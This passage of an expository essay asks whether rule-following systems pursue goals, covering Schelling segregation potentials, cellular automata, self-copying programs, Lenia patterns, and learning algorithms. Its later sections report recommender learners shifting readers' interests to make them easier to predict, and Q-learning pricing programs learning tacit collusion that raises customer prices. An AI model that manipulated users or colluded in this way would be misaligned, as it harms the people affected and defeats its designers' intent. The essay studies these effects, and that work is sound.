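It would be natural to guess that these moves increase total satisfaction. But each move also affects the neighbours whom the agent leaves and those whom it joins, and the rule ignores them. To find the right quantity, imagine filling a block one agent at a time and noting how satisfied each agent is on arrival. If u(n) is the satisfaction of an agent in a block of n agents, then that block contributes

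u(1) + u(2) + … + u(n)

and the potential is the sum of these contributions over all blocks. When an agent leaves a block of 50, the potential loses u(50), which is exactly that agent's satisfaction before the move. If the agent joins a block of 60, the potential gains u(61), which is exactly its satisfaction afterwards. The potential therefore changes by whatever the mover gains. Grauwin and his colleagues call it a link function and write it as an integral, because their blocks are large.

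The highest potential is not in the city that suits everyone. The agents end up crowded into 20 blocks, and the other 16 stand empty:

| | Evenly spread | Segregated |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in use | 36, each 50% full | 20, each about 90% full |
| Average satisfaction | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total satisfaction | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| Potential | about 900 | about 1,140 |

In the evenly spread city, nobody can gain by moving, because an agent who moves becomes the 51st in another block and has a satisfaction of 0.99. But if one agent moves anyway, the satisfaction of the 49 left behind drops to 0.98, and any of them can now gain by moving to another block. Each departure makes the block worse for those who remain, so it may empty completely.

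### How special are models with a potential?

Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2012), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, worked out which two-colour versions of Schelling's model have a potential. In a city of separate blocks, a potential exists if the two colours affect each other's satisfaction symmetrically, or if there are no vacant flats. If each agent's neighbourhood is centred on its home, as on Schelling's chessboard, a potential exists only if satisfaction is a linear function of the number of neighbours of each colour. Schelling's own rule doesn't meet this condition because it has a threshold.

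In *Socioeconomic agents as active matter in nonequilibrium Sakoda-Schelling models*, Zakine, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2023) use three agents on five sites to show how a potential can fail to exist. The agents' gains do not cancel out around a loop of four arrangements, much like the gains along the two routes through Yildiz's modified game. They write that, for selfish agents without a central planner, a global quantity of this kind exists only in "a limited number of carefully chosen models". Yet the agents in their simulations still crowded together, reaching densities of about 0.58 in the dense areas when every agent would have preferred 0.5. So a tendency can persist in a more realistic model that lacks the potential that once explained it, and the lack of a potential is not evidence that a system has no tendency.

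Small changes to the rule can change the behaviour it produces. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compared 54 variants and found three classes of behaviour, only one of which matches Schelling's result that mild preferences are enough for segregation. The other two look pathological. Behaviour was also more realistic when agents' satisfaction varied continuously than when they were either satisfied or not. A potential worked out for one variant may therefore be a poor guide to another that sounds almost the same.

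### Does the city pursue its potential?

There is a good case that it does. The potential is derived from the rule, so it avoids the problem with utility functions that copy a system's history, which are fitted to a finished run. It can also be used to predict how the city will respond to disturbances. If an official moves ten agents from the crowded blocks into an empty one, their satisfaction will be only 0.2, so they will tend to go back. If the official moves fifty, their satisfaction will be 1, others will follow them, and the block will stay in use. No agent can observe the potential of the whole city, but each agent's own gain equals the change in it, so the agents indirectly have the information they need to raise it.

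A potential can also show that a rival hypothesis is wrong. Someone who watched the prisoner's dilemma might conclude that the players were trying to minimize their total payoff, since it fell with every move. But if the payoff for mutual defection is raised from 1 each to 4 each, both players will still defect, and the total will go from 6 to 5 to 8. The potential, recalculated from the new payoffs, rises from 0 to 2 to 6 and so predicts both moves.

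But this example also supports the opposite view. Changing a payoff changed the potential, but the players went on improving their own payoffs as before. That makes the potential look like a running total of gains that the individual moves already explain. It also isn't unique if all we require is that it rises with every move, since 0, 1 and 2 would do as well as 0, 2 and 3. And a system that can only raise its potential cannot lower it temporarily to reach a higher value, which is why the two triangles stay one link short of unanimity.

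When the city leaves the evenly spread state, a small loss comes before the rise to a higher potential, which looks like a detour. But the chance that the first agent moves depends only on the size of that agent's loss, and would be the same if no gain could follow. In a noisy system, a step backwards followed by a larger gain is therefore weak evidence of pursuit, unless such steps are more common when a larger gain can follow.

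The city seems to pursue its potential about as much as a marble pursues the bottom of a bowl. Flint would count both as weak optimising systems. Bedau would ask who benefits from the result, and in this city hardly anyone does. For someone who wants to change the city, it matters more that they can use the potential to distinguish in advance between moving ten agents and moving fifty.

### Rules that go round in circles

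A rule that can return to an earlier state has no potential that rises with every move, for the same reason that the pair of neurons had none. The blinking bars left by one of the damaged gliders repeat every two ticks, so the Game of Life as a whole has no such potential. Conversely, any finite system that cannot return to an earlier state has one, though it may only be the trivial one, which is the largest number of moves that could still follow, with a minus sign so that it rises.

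Kari (1994), in *Rice theorem for the limit-sets of cellular-automata*, proved that for one large class of questions, no general method can take any rule and work out where it leads. A cellular automaton is a system like Life, in which infinitely many cells, each with finitely many possible values, all update at once by the same local rule. Its limit set contains every arrangement of the cells that can still occur after any number of steps, which excludes an arrangement that can occur only in the first hundred.

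Kari's theorem states that every non-trivial property of limit sets is undecidable, even if the cells form a single row. Di Lena and Margara (2009), in *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata*, give the exact meaning of these terms:

- A property is non-trivial if some cellular automata have it and others do not.
- It is a property of limit sets if any two automata with the same limit set either both have it or both lack it.
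- It is undecidable if no single procedure can take any local rule and always give the right answer, yes or no.

No procedure can decide for every rule whether all starting arrangements end up in the same uniform state. The same is true of deciding whether a given pattern occurs in the rule's limit set, which is the set of arrangements that can still occur however long the rule has run. If "this rule seeks clusters" means that its limit set contains only clustered arrangements, no general test for it exists.

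Some rules are still predictable. If a rule turns every cell white, its limit set clearly contains only the all-white arrangement. The theorem also covers only which arrangements are in the limit set, not how the automaton moves among them. Di Lena and Margara point out that a general procedure can answer some questions about this movement, such as whether a row of cells has any arrangement that repeats after five steps. They prove that no general procedure can answer others, including whether the automaton leaves every arrangement in its limit set unchanged.

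Kari's theorem allows the cells to have any number of possible values. Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, found that the questions remain undecidable for a row of cells with only two values each, with one exception. A procedure can decide whether the limit set contains every possible arrangement. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice’s theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proved the same undecidability for a version of the limit set meant to leave out behaviour that arises only from unusual starting arrangements.

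A list of a hundred numbers or a city of 3,600 flats is finite, so Kari's theorem does not apply to it. In principle, a computer could answer any question about its long-run behaviour by going through all its states, but a hundred elements with two values each already have more than 10³⁰ states. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot, 2025) shows that, for finite networks whose elements all update at once, every non-trivial question in a broad class about their behaviour is NP-hard or coNP-hard. If a general method could answer any one of these questions in a time that grows only as some power of the size of the network's description, it would settle an open problem by proving that P equals NP. Even deciding whether a network has a state in which it would stay at rest is this hard. But a majority network whose elements take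 turns always has such a state, because the number of agreeing links cannot rise forever.

A designer might only want to check whether a rule can ever raise a particular quantity. *A new dimension sensitive property for cellular automata* (Bernardi, Durand and colleagues, 2005) studies a simple case in which each cell holds a number and the quantity is the total. There is a quick way to check whether a rule always keeps the total the same. For a single row of cells, a procedure can also decide whether a rule can ever increase the total. For grids of two or more dimensions, no procedure can decide this for every rule, so a designer may need a separate argument for their particular rule, like the one about a single element and its links.

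## Do patterns in artificial worlds pursue their own survival?

When nobody can work out in advance what a rule increases, we can run it and disturb whatever appears. The patterns that appear often last, so survival is an obvious candidate for a goal that nobody intended. The best evidence comes from two kinds of artificial world. In one, random programs overwrite each other until copies of a few related programs fill the memory. In the other, soft-edged blobs glide across a grid and regain their shape after running into things.

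### From random bytes to copiers

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 tapes, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions in a language adapted from Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. The instructions move two pointers along the tape, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a single byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code until a pointer reaches a zero, but none of them copies a whole program.

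Each round, or epoch, has four steps:

1. The simulation pairs tapes at random and joins each pair end to end, making 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined tape as one program, starting from the left, until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters. Code and data share the tape, so a running program can rewrite both halves.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns the halves to the soup.
4. It changes a few bytes at random, at a default rate of 0.024%.

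The simulation never adds, removes or scores tapes. At first the programs do almost nothing, but in some runs a program appears that copies itself over whatever tape is to its right. The researchers extracted one such program, a short loop that copies a byte, moves both pointers and repeats. It writes the copy backwards, but the copy still works because the code reads the same in both directions.

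To detect a takeover, they compressed the soup. Random bytes hardly compress at all, whereas a soup full of copies shrinks to very little. By this measure, copiers took over 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The controls address the suspicion that the copiers were there by luck:

- Without random changes in step 4, takeovers were about as common. When the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings, about half the runs ended in a takeover.
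- In runs of only 128 epochs, takeovers happened 3 times in 1,000, so few soups can have contained a successful copier from the start.
- When they added one hand-written copier to a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. A lone copier is easy to lose, partly because half the time it is the right-hand tape and the code on its left can overwrite it.

Whether copiers emerge depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, copiers never emerged on their own, even in a variant that allows a copier of 25 bytes, although a hand-written copier often took over the soup. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest copier largely explains the difference.

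### Why a growing share is not yet a goal

A takeover looks like a drive to reproduce, but simple arithmetic is enough to produce one. Suppose that a copier always succeeds when it is on the left and that nothing ever destroys it. If copiers make up a share x of the soup, then a fraction x(1 − x) of the pairs have a copier on the left and something else on the right. Each of these pairs produces one new copier. There are half as many pairs as tapes, so in one epoch the share grows by

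x(1 − x)/2

While copiers are rare, their number grows by 50% per epoch. At that rate, copies of a single copier would fill half of the 131,072 tapes in about thirty epochs. The program does the same thing in the last of those epochs as in the first. It does not detect its share of the soup or adjust when that share falls.

One could still ask whether a single program pursues copying itself. It copies itself successfully with almost any tape on its right, but only because it ignores that tape's contents. The extracted copier's loop checks whether a byte is zero but never whether the copy matches the original, so in Levin's terms it is an open-loop process.

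In a run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared around epoch 2,355. It could not handle zeros, which end a loop. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of copiers eventually took over. A similar replacement happened without zeros when the team simulated the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. Programs that copied themselves by one method filled the grid, until programs with a more robust method replaced them.

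So the population got past an obstacle that had stopped the individual program, which makes a better case for pursuit at the level of the soup. But this survival is odd, because the copying continued while the programs that had been doing it disappeared.

### Does the soup search for copiers?

The 2024 paper concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, not simply by chance. Two of its researchers have since helped revise this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that identifies a copier without waiting for it to take over. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations. Roughly, the program counts as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are preserved.

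With the detector, they could compare the soup with a lottery that simply makes up programs:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| The soup, with programs running and rewriting each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
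| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one tape apart, so a program can copy itself without first lining them up. Knierim and colleagues also tried a process that changed only one byte in 200 at a time. With the best mixture of bytes, it produced a copier after 1.9 million programs, still sooner than the soup did.

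There is no sign here that the soup steers toward copying. It does outperform the simplest random search by a factor of about six, so interaction helps. But anyone who knows that a copier needs many instructions can easily specify a better random search. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in another language.

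The revision also undermines one explanation of how copiers form. In his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas describes them as the product of mergers, in which short, imperfect copiers combine into larger and better ones. Knierim and colleagues defined a merger as a single copy of a run of bytes that had never been copied together before. They then cancelled any interaction in which a merger built on too many earlier ones. Copiers still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits. Even when the researchers forbade all copying, so that programs could only add and subtract, 40% of very long runs produced a copier. Copiers can therefore form without mergers. The limits did stop them from taking over the soup, however, so their share of it cannot grow without mergers.

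### A smoother Game of Life

Lenia is a continuous relative of the Game of Life, and its patterns are a stronger case because they repair themselves. Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, replaced live and dead cells with values anywhere between 0 and 1. At each step, every cell does three things:

1. It takes a weighted average U of the values around it, with most of the weight in a ring some distance away.
2. A growth function G turns U into a number between −1 and 1.
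3. The cell adds a small fraction of that number to its own value, and stops at 0 or 1.

In symbols,

new value = old value + Δt × G(U)

where Δt is the size of the step. The best-known moving pattern is a rounded glider called Orbium. *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* (2024) gives its growth function as

G(U) = 2e^(−(U − 0.15)²/(2 × 0.015²)) − 1

A cell grows only when U, which measures how full its surroundings are, lies between about 0.132 and 0.168, and it shrinks outside that range. To move, a pattern has to keep growing at the front and dying at the back, so almost any disturbance could upset the balance.

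Chan catalogued more than 400 kinds of pattern, and found many of them with a program that let a person pick promising ones and vary them. People therefore selected these patterns for holding together but not for surviving collisions, and many that glide through empty space die when they hit something.

### Rules selected for getting past obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for rules whose patterns survive collisions. They added obstacles that destroy any part of a pattern that touches them. A pattern receives no other signal from an obstacle, so it can respond only to the damage.

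Their program picked a target position and adjusted the 132 numbers that define the rule, along with the starting pattern, so that a compact blob would be at the target after 50 steps. It then chose targets further away, and eventually ones among randomly placed obstacles. This in effect selected for speed, holding together and recovering from damage. The search rewarded patterns for getting past obstacles, so that ability was intended even though nobody wrote the rule by hand.

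The search found 1,600 rules, of which 486 produced stable moving patterns. In a further test, 261 of these survived at least 95% of the obstacle courses. According to a 2024 preprint of the same title, each pattern faced 50 courses of 2,000 steps, with 23 obstacles in random places and one more directly in its path.

A random search with the same number of simulation runs tried 117,000 rules and found only 30 stable moving patterns, but 20 of them passed the same test. That is two thirds, compared with just over half of the patterns from the directed search. With only 30 cases, the difference may be chance, and the directed search found faster patterns that coped better with moving obstacles. Still, nobody had selected the rules behind those 20 patterns for getting past obstacles. The directed search made tough patterns far easier to find, but toughness seems fairly common among Lenia patterns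 that can move at all.

The selected patterns also had abilities that the search had not rewarded. They survived when cells updated at random times rather than all at once, and most survived shrinking or enlargement. Several could meet others of their kind without merging. But fast obstacles killed many of them, and small or symmetrical starting discs often died out.

When the experimenters erased part of a pattern, it regrew its shape but moved off in a new direction. The search had rewarded reaching a particular place, so anyone who inferred the pattern's "goal" from that training target would have guessed wrong.

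### What does a Lenia pattern avoid?

In a more recent experiment, nobody had selected for the behaviour in question. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, took four moving patterns from Chan's catalogue and placed them among "blind" regions, which the cells leave out when they calculate their averages. If A is the grid of values, K holds the weights and B is 1 in blind places and 0 elsewhere, the average becomes

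U = [K ∗ (A(1 − B))] / [K ∗ (1 − B)]

where ∗ means taking the weighted sum around each cell. The numerator counts only what is visible, and the denominator scales the result up to make up for what is missing.

Cool and colleagues started each pattern at the centre of ten layouts, facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for up to 2,000 steps, for 14,400 runs in all. To decide whether a pattern had kept its form, they listed its cell values from largest to smallest and compared the list with a typical one for that pattern. For example, the lists 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 differ by an average of about 0.07. They counted a pattern as recovered if, over five steps in a row, its average distance from the typical list was within the range seen in 5,400 undisturbed snapshots. This measure ignores where the values are, so a scrambled pattern could in principle pass as intact, but they report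 that it reliably distinguishes intact patterns from dead, exploded and transformed ones.

Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from blind regions. Orbium, which survived longest on average, began to turn before any of its body entered one, and did best when it approached at an angle. K4s often followed the edge of a region and then left in a new direction. Sometimes it collapsed into a pulsating shape and came out the other way. K6s also moved along edges, and could survive for a long time with much of its surroundings hidden. The fourth, S1s, usually died soon after meeting a blind region.

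The researchers named this behaviour agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown, but the name attributes too much to the pattern. Each cell receives only the average of its neighbourhood, so it can't distinguish a hidden region from an occupied one. Suppose half of a cell's neighbourhood is hidden and the visible half averages 0.15. The cell then behaves as if the whole neighbourhood averaged 0.15, which for Orbium means growing as fast as possible. If the hidden half were visible and empty, the average would be 0.075 and the cell would shrink. At the front edge of a pattern, the hidden part usually would be empty, so hiding it raises the average that the cell receives.

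Cool and colleagues' own explanation is better. They covered one three-by-three-cell spot at a time across the whole of each pattern. A blind spot on either flank turned the pattern toward the opposite side. The spots that caused the sharpest turns lay next to those that killed the pattern or stopped it from recovering. Every large turn came with a long, badly distorted recovery, but many such recoveries involved hardly any turn. In K6s, no spot was fatal and the turns were weak.

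K6s turns away from missing information less readily than Orbium does, which would be hard to explain if avoiding it were the patterns' goal. This behaviour fits better with the idea that the patterns are restoring their form, which Cool and colleagues call "a more fundamental goal", and that turning is a side effect of the repair. Because the rule treats all directions alike, nothing brings a pattern back to its old heading.

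A marble in a long gutter behaves similarly. If someone pushes it up the side, it always rolls back to the bottom, though perhaps at a different point along the gutter. However, nothing about the gutter makes the marble move away from whatever pushed it. Three of the Lenia patterns do move away from what pushes them and one does not, and nobody yet knows how to tell from a rule whether its patterns will do so.

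### How the copiers and the Lenia patterns fare under disturbance

The table applies the five kinds of disturbance described earlier to a copying program, to the copiers' share of the soup and to the form of a moving Lenia pattern.

| Disturbance | One copying program | Copiers' share of the soup | Form of a Lenia pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the start | passes: it copies over almost any tape | passes in 40% of runs | mostly passes, but some starting discs die |
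| Undo progress | fails if the damage hits its copying code | untried once copiers are established | passes when experimenters erase part of the pattern |
| Block the usual route | fails: zeros stopped the first copier in the traced run | mixed: new copiers got past zeros, but limits on mergers prevented takeovers | mostly passes, except with fast obstacles |
| Move the target | untried | untried | untried |
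| Remove information | copying continues, so it does not depend on error correction | no program has this information in the first place | three patterns often survive, one usually dies |

The untried case in the second row would be easy to run. An experimenter could wait for a takeover and then replace 99% of the tapes with random bytes. The copiers' share would very probably recover, because the remaining thousand or so would multiply as before. That would show persistence, but the growth formula already predicts it without assuming any response to the loss.

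In Lenia, as in the program that finds the square root of two, the first two tests are equivalent, because erasing part of a pattern is the same as starting from an incomplete one. Obstacles and blind regions are more informative because they change the surroundings, and the change persists. Blind regions also provide evidence of error correction that is missing for the copiers. When cells receive false information about their neighbours, the pattern's form is damaged, so maintaining it must depend on that information.

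Hamon and colleagues came close to moving the target when they added a disc that attracts the pattern, which let them lead it around the grid. But they had to add a new rule to create the attraction, so they gave the pattern a destination rather than changing one it already had. For form, the test would be to find a small change that makes a pattern maintain a different shape just as reliably. K4s doesn't meet this test when it collapses into its pulsating shape, because it soon returns to the old one.

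### Does selection explain everything?

The strongest objection to all this is that the patterns can be explained without mentioning goals. Things that last are still there when someone looks, and things that copy themselves are there in large numbers. *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016) argues that the purposes we see in living things result from variation and selection and do not cause anything. Antikythera's text explains self-copying programs in the same way. It says a program that reproduces is more "dynamically stable" than one that does not, because its pattern outlasts any particular tape. *How Information Evolves* (2026) goes further and does not rely on copying. In its model, patterns that last longer are more often available as parts for new patterns, and this alone makes a few durable forms dominate.

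The objection seems right about the takeover of the soup. We can predict from selection that the copiers' share will grow, roughly how fast, and that better copiers will replace worse ones. Saying that the soup "wants" copiers would not help us predict anything more.

In Lenia, by contrast, selection of this kind barely operates. Chan found no pattern that reproduces, though Hamon and colleagues later saw some collisions produce a third pattern. Different kinds of pattern usually cannot compete either. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) points out that each kind needs its own rule, so they cannot share a world. People and search programs selected the patterns instead, and the people who built Chan's catalogue did not test for blind regions, which Cool and colleagues introduced later.

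Orbium and S1s both glide indefinitely if nothing disturbs them, which is how both came to be in the catalogue. If "stable" means only that, stability cannot explain why Orbium usually turns away from a blind region while S1s dies. Someone who holds the objection could still say that Orbium survives simply because it is stable, meaning that it returns to the same form after many kinds of disturbance. But that is persistence, one of the two conditions that Nagel proposed for goal-directedness.

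Selection explains how a system came to exist, whereas the tests for pursuit concern what the system does now. A falcon can be trying to catch a vole even though natural selection explains why falcons chase them. A history of selection also doesn't show that something is pursuing a goal, since the copiers have such a history and their code never checks its own results. A person who wanted to get rid of a Lenia pattern could ignore its history. It would be more useful to know that a small blind spot can destroy an Orbium if placed at its front, while the same blind spot on its flank may only turn it.

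## Do learning algorithms pursue results nobody asked for?

A learning algorithm changes its own behaviour as it runs, unlike a Lenia world, which keeps the same rule throughout. It has a *policy*, which determines what the system does in each situation, and a learning rule, which adjusts the policy according to the results. Designers choose a score and write the learning rule, often a single line of arithmetic, but they do not write the policy, which may be a table with hundreds of entries or a network with billions of numbers.

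A policy can therefore acquire tendencies its designers did not put there. Sometimes a flawed score is the cause, as with the sorting program that overwrites every number with zero. But the learning procedure also affects which policy emerges, so two systems with the same score can do opposite things.

### Playing against one's own past

Suppose a program recommends news and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning what its readers like, or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a designer can prevent this manipulation by making the program count only its immediate score. Changing the readers raises the score only later, so such a program should have no incentive to do it.

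They built a tiny test. At every step, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its own previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner half a point more on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one. But cooperating adds a whole point to the next reward, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight, so the learner was supposed to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

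The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the loop compares their latest rewards, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters all the learning rates. The rewards in the table stayed the same, but when the population was large and the comparisons were frequent, the learners often ended up cooperating more than they defected. Similarly, in a prediction task, learners in an outer loop made a wrong forecast of one quantity, which made another easier to predict at the next step.

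The table shows how this can happen. A habitual cooperator usually receives the benefit of its own last move, so it earns 0 when the loop compares rewards. A habitual defector earns −1/2, so the loop replaces it with a copy of the cooperator. This happens even if the loop intervenes after every step, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step.

To suppress the behaviour, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A cooperator still loses half a point, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. If half of the previous occupants cooperated, cooperators now average −1/2 and defectors average 0, so the loop copies the defectors. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training, although cooperation sometimes remained as high as 20% when ten learners were compared at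 every step.

The cooperating learners could not have been planning ahead, because each learner's entire policy was one number, its probability of defecting. The outer loop responded to long-run reward, and it could do so only while each learner's actions affected its own later rewards.

Short-sighted learners can also cooperate without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. They again gave the future no weight, but in three of five runs the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly defected straight after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperated straight after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Because it did not keep track of its previous action, it could wrongly estimate that cooperating was as good as defecting, which made it appear to value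 future rewards.

Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing people an article made them more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues stress that the simulation was built so that some drift would happen anyway, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop can add to it. Their recommender was also a one-layer network, far simpler than any in use today. Still, the experiments show that changing only the training procedure can bring out behaviour that the score had seemed to rule out.

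### Two programs that set prices

The best-known case of learning algorithms doing something nobody asked for comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learners set the prices of competing products. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm chose the best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, whereas a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The programs could choose among 15 prices covering slightly more than this range. Each program observed both prices from the previous period, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations.

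A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate for every price in every situation: how much profit will follow, now and later, if it charges this price? After each period, it updates the one estimate it has just tested. With the values used in the main experiment, the update is

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

For example, if the old estimate is 6.00, the profit is 0.32 and the best estimate in the next situation is 6.20, the new estimate is 6.03. The programs choose prices at random at first, but over time they increasingly choose whichever price has the highest estimate. They typically took between several hundred thousand and several million periods to settle.

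Calvano and colleagues gave the programs no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate except through prices. In the main experiment, the programs still gained 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make compared with competing firms. With other learning rates and amounts of random exploration, they gained between 70% and 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

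High prices alone don't show that anything is keeping them high. Neither program may have learned that a lower price would earn more. Once the random choices have died away, neither program charges a lower price, so even a very long record of their normal behaviour could not show which explanation is right. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let it follow its own table again.

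The other program cut its price in the next period, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then went back up, in most cases within five to seven periods. The undercutting lost money overall in more than 95% of cases, typically 3–4% of discounted profits. Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme, and many reserve "collusion" for high prices that such a scheme supports. In the terms used earlier, the experimenters had undone progress, and the response both restored the prices and made the disturbance unprofitable.

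Two controls supported their interpretation. When they lowered the weight on future profits from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, as expected if the prospect of later losses had been deterring price cuts. Programs without memory, which cannot punish price cuts, also made only modest gains. However, profits rose slightly again as the weight fell further towards zero, which fits the interpretation less well. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect on the speed of learning.

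The researchers also thought the prices were not just returning mechanically to a resting point. Their reason was that after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them, whereas a marble pushed up the side of a bowl and released rolls back down without first climbing higher.

### What if someone raises the price?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same response to a forced price cut. The average price before the disturbance was 1.775, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. This benefits the rival, so it has nothing to punish. Yet in 960 of the pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and then the old prices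 returned.

Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. This doesn't by itself rule out punishment, because a rule could punish every departure from the agreed price, including generous ones. A result about the return to the old prices weakens the case for punishment more. Once learning stops, the two tables together form a fixed rule that takes each of the 225 situations to another one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced where every situation led. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 situations led to the same price pair or the same cycle of prices, so those algorithms would have returned to it after any disturbance.

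Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same figure, 92% of sessions, and took it as a sign that the programs systematically restart cooperation. For comparison, the 2026 paper tested pairs of tables filled with random numbers. These also returned to their old prices after 70% of forced cuts, though they took about 14 periods instead of 5. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable and raised the price the tables settled at, but much of the tendency to return was already present in untrained tables.

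This also weakens the argument from the extra price cuts. The cuts rule out a smooth return to the resting point, like a marble's. But a table can set any prices at the next step, so prices may fall before they rise even without punishment.

The programs did worse under other disturbances. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs and kept their tables fixed, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. They also paired each program with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. A program that was good at keeping prices high should not have undercut this opponent, but 77% of the programs did so within four periods.

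Finally, they calculated the most profitable plan against each program's own partner. This plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, although undercutting for a single period still lost money in 92% of pairs. The partner's response therefore deters a simple price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. On this account, prices stay high because neither program ever tries the more profitable plan.

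This conflicts with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions neither program could do better against the other, and they put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of 1,024 pairs. When they retrained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average possible gain was still 10.4%. They suggest that the earlier calculation covered only a single departure from the learned policy. The original description is ambiguous because it refers to best responses but also to solving linear equations, which would suit a fixed later policy better than an optimal one. Anyone could check by calculating both figures from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's published tables.

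So a trained pair keeps its prices high much as a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl, and only while the same two programs are matched. The case for pursuit is a little better if the programs continue to learn. When Calvano and colleagues changed the partners with learning switched on, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The old policies didn't work with a new partner, but further learning moved prices back up. Similarly, in the soup of copying programs, the population got past an obstacle that had stopped the individual copier.

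### High prices without punishment

If punishment doesn't explain the high prices, the learning procedure might. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise several earlier results that suggest this. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted learners reach competitive prices if, after each period, they also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge. Hansen and colleagues got high prices from algorithms that could not punish anyone.

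*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) proposes a mechanism called spontaneous coupling. Suppose two programs are charging a high price. One tries a low price, profits at first, and keeps it. Its rival now earns little at the high price, so it switches to the low price too. With both prices low, each program's estimate of the low price's value falls, and they drift back to the high price. These estimates reflect periods when both prices were low, so each program underestimates what it could gain by undercutting alone. The short-sighted Q-learner that played against its own past made much the same error. The paper finds that this pattern disappears if the program updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate.

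*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) tested this idea by keeping some learners with the same partners and shuffling the partners of others, much as Krueger and colleagues shuffled environments. Lasting partnerships raised prices even when the learners could not see their rival's price and so could not punish each other. The value tables of regular partners also grew more alike, as coupling predicts, while those of shuffled partners did not. When the rival's price was visible, the signs of coupling were much weaker, and some learners may have learned to punish.

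Some pricing algorithms do learn to punish undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can keep prices high without any punishment under some conditions, and that under others they adopt a rule that punishes undercutting forever. The Q-learner in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) settled on a rule that punishes a departure for exactly one period. Customers pay the high prices with or without punishment, but which rule an algorithm learns depends on the market and the details of learning, so an observer has to test each system separately.

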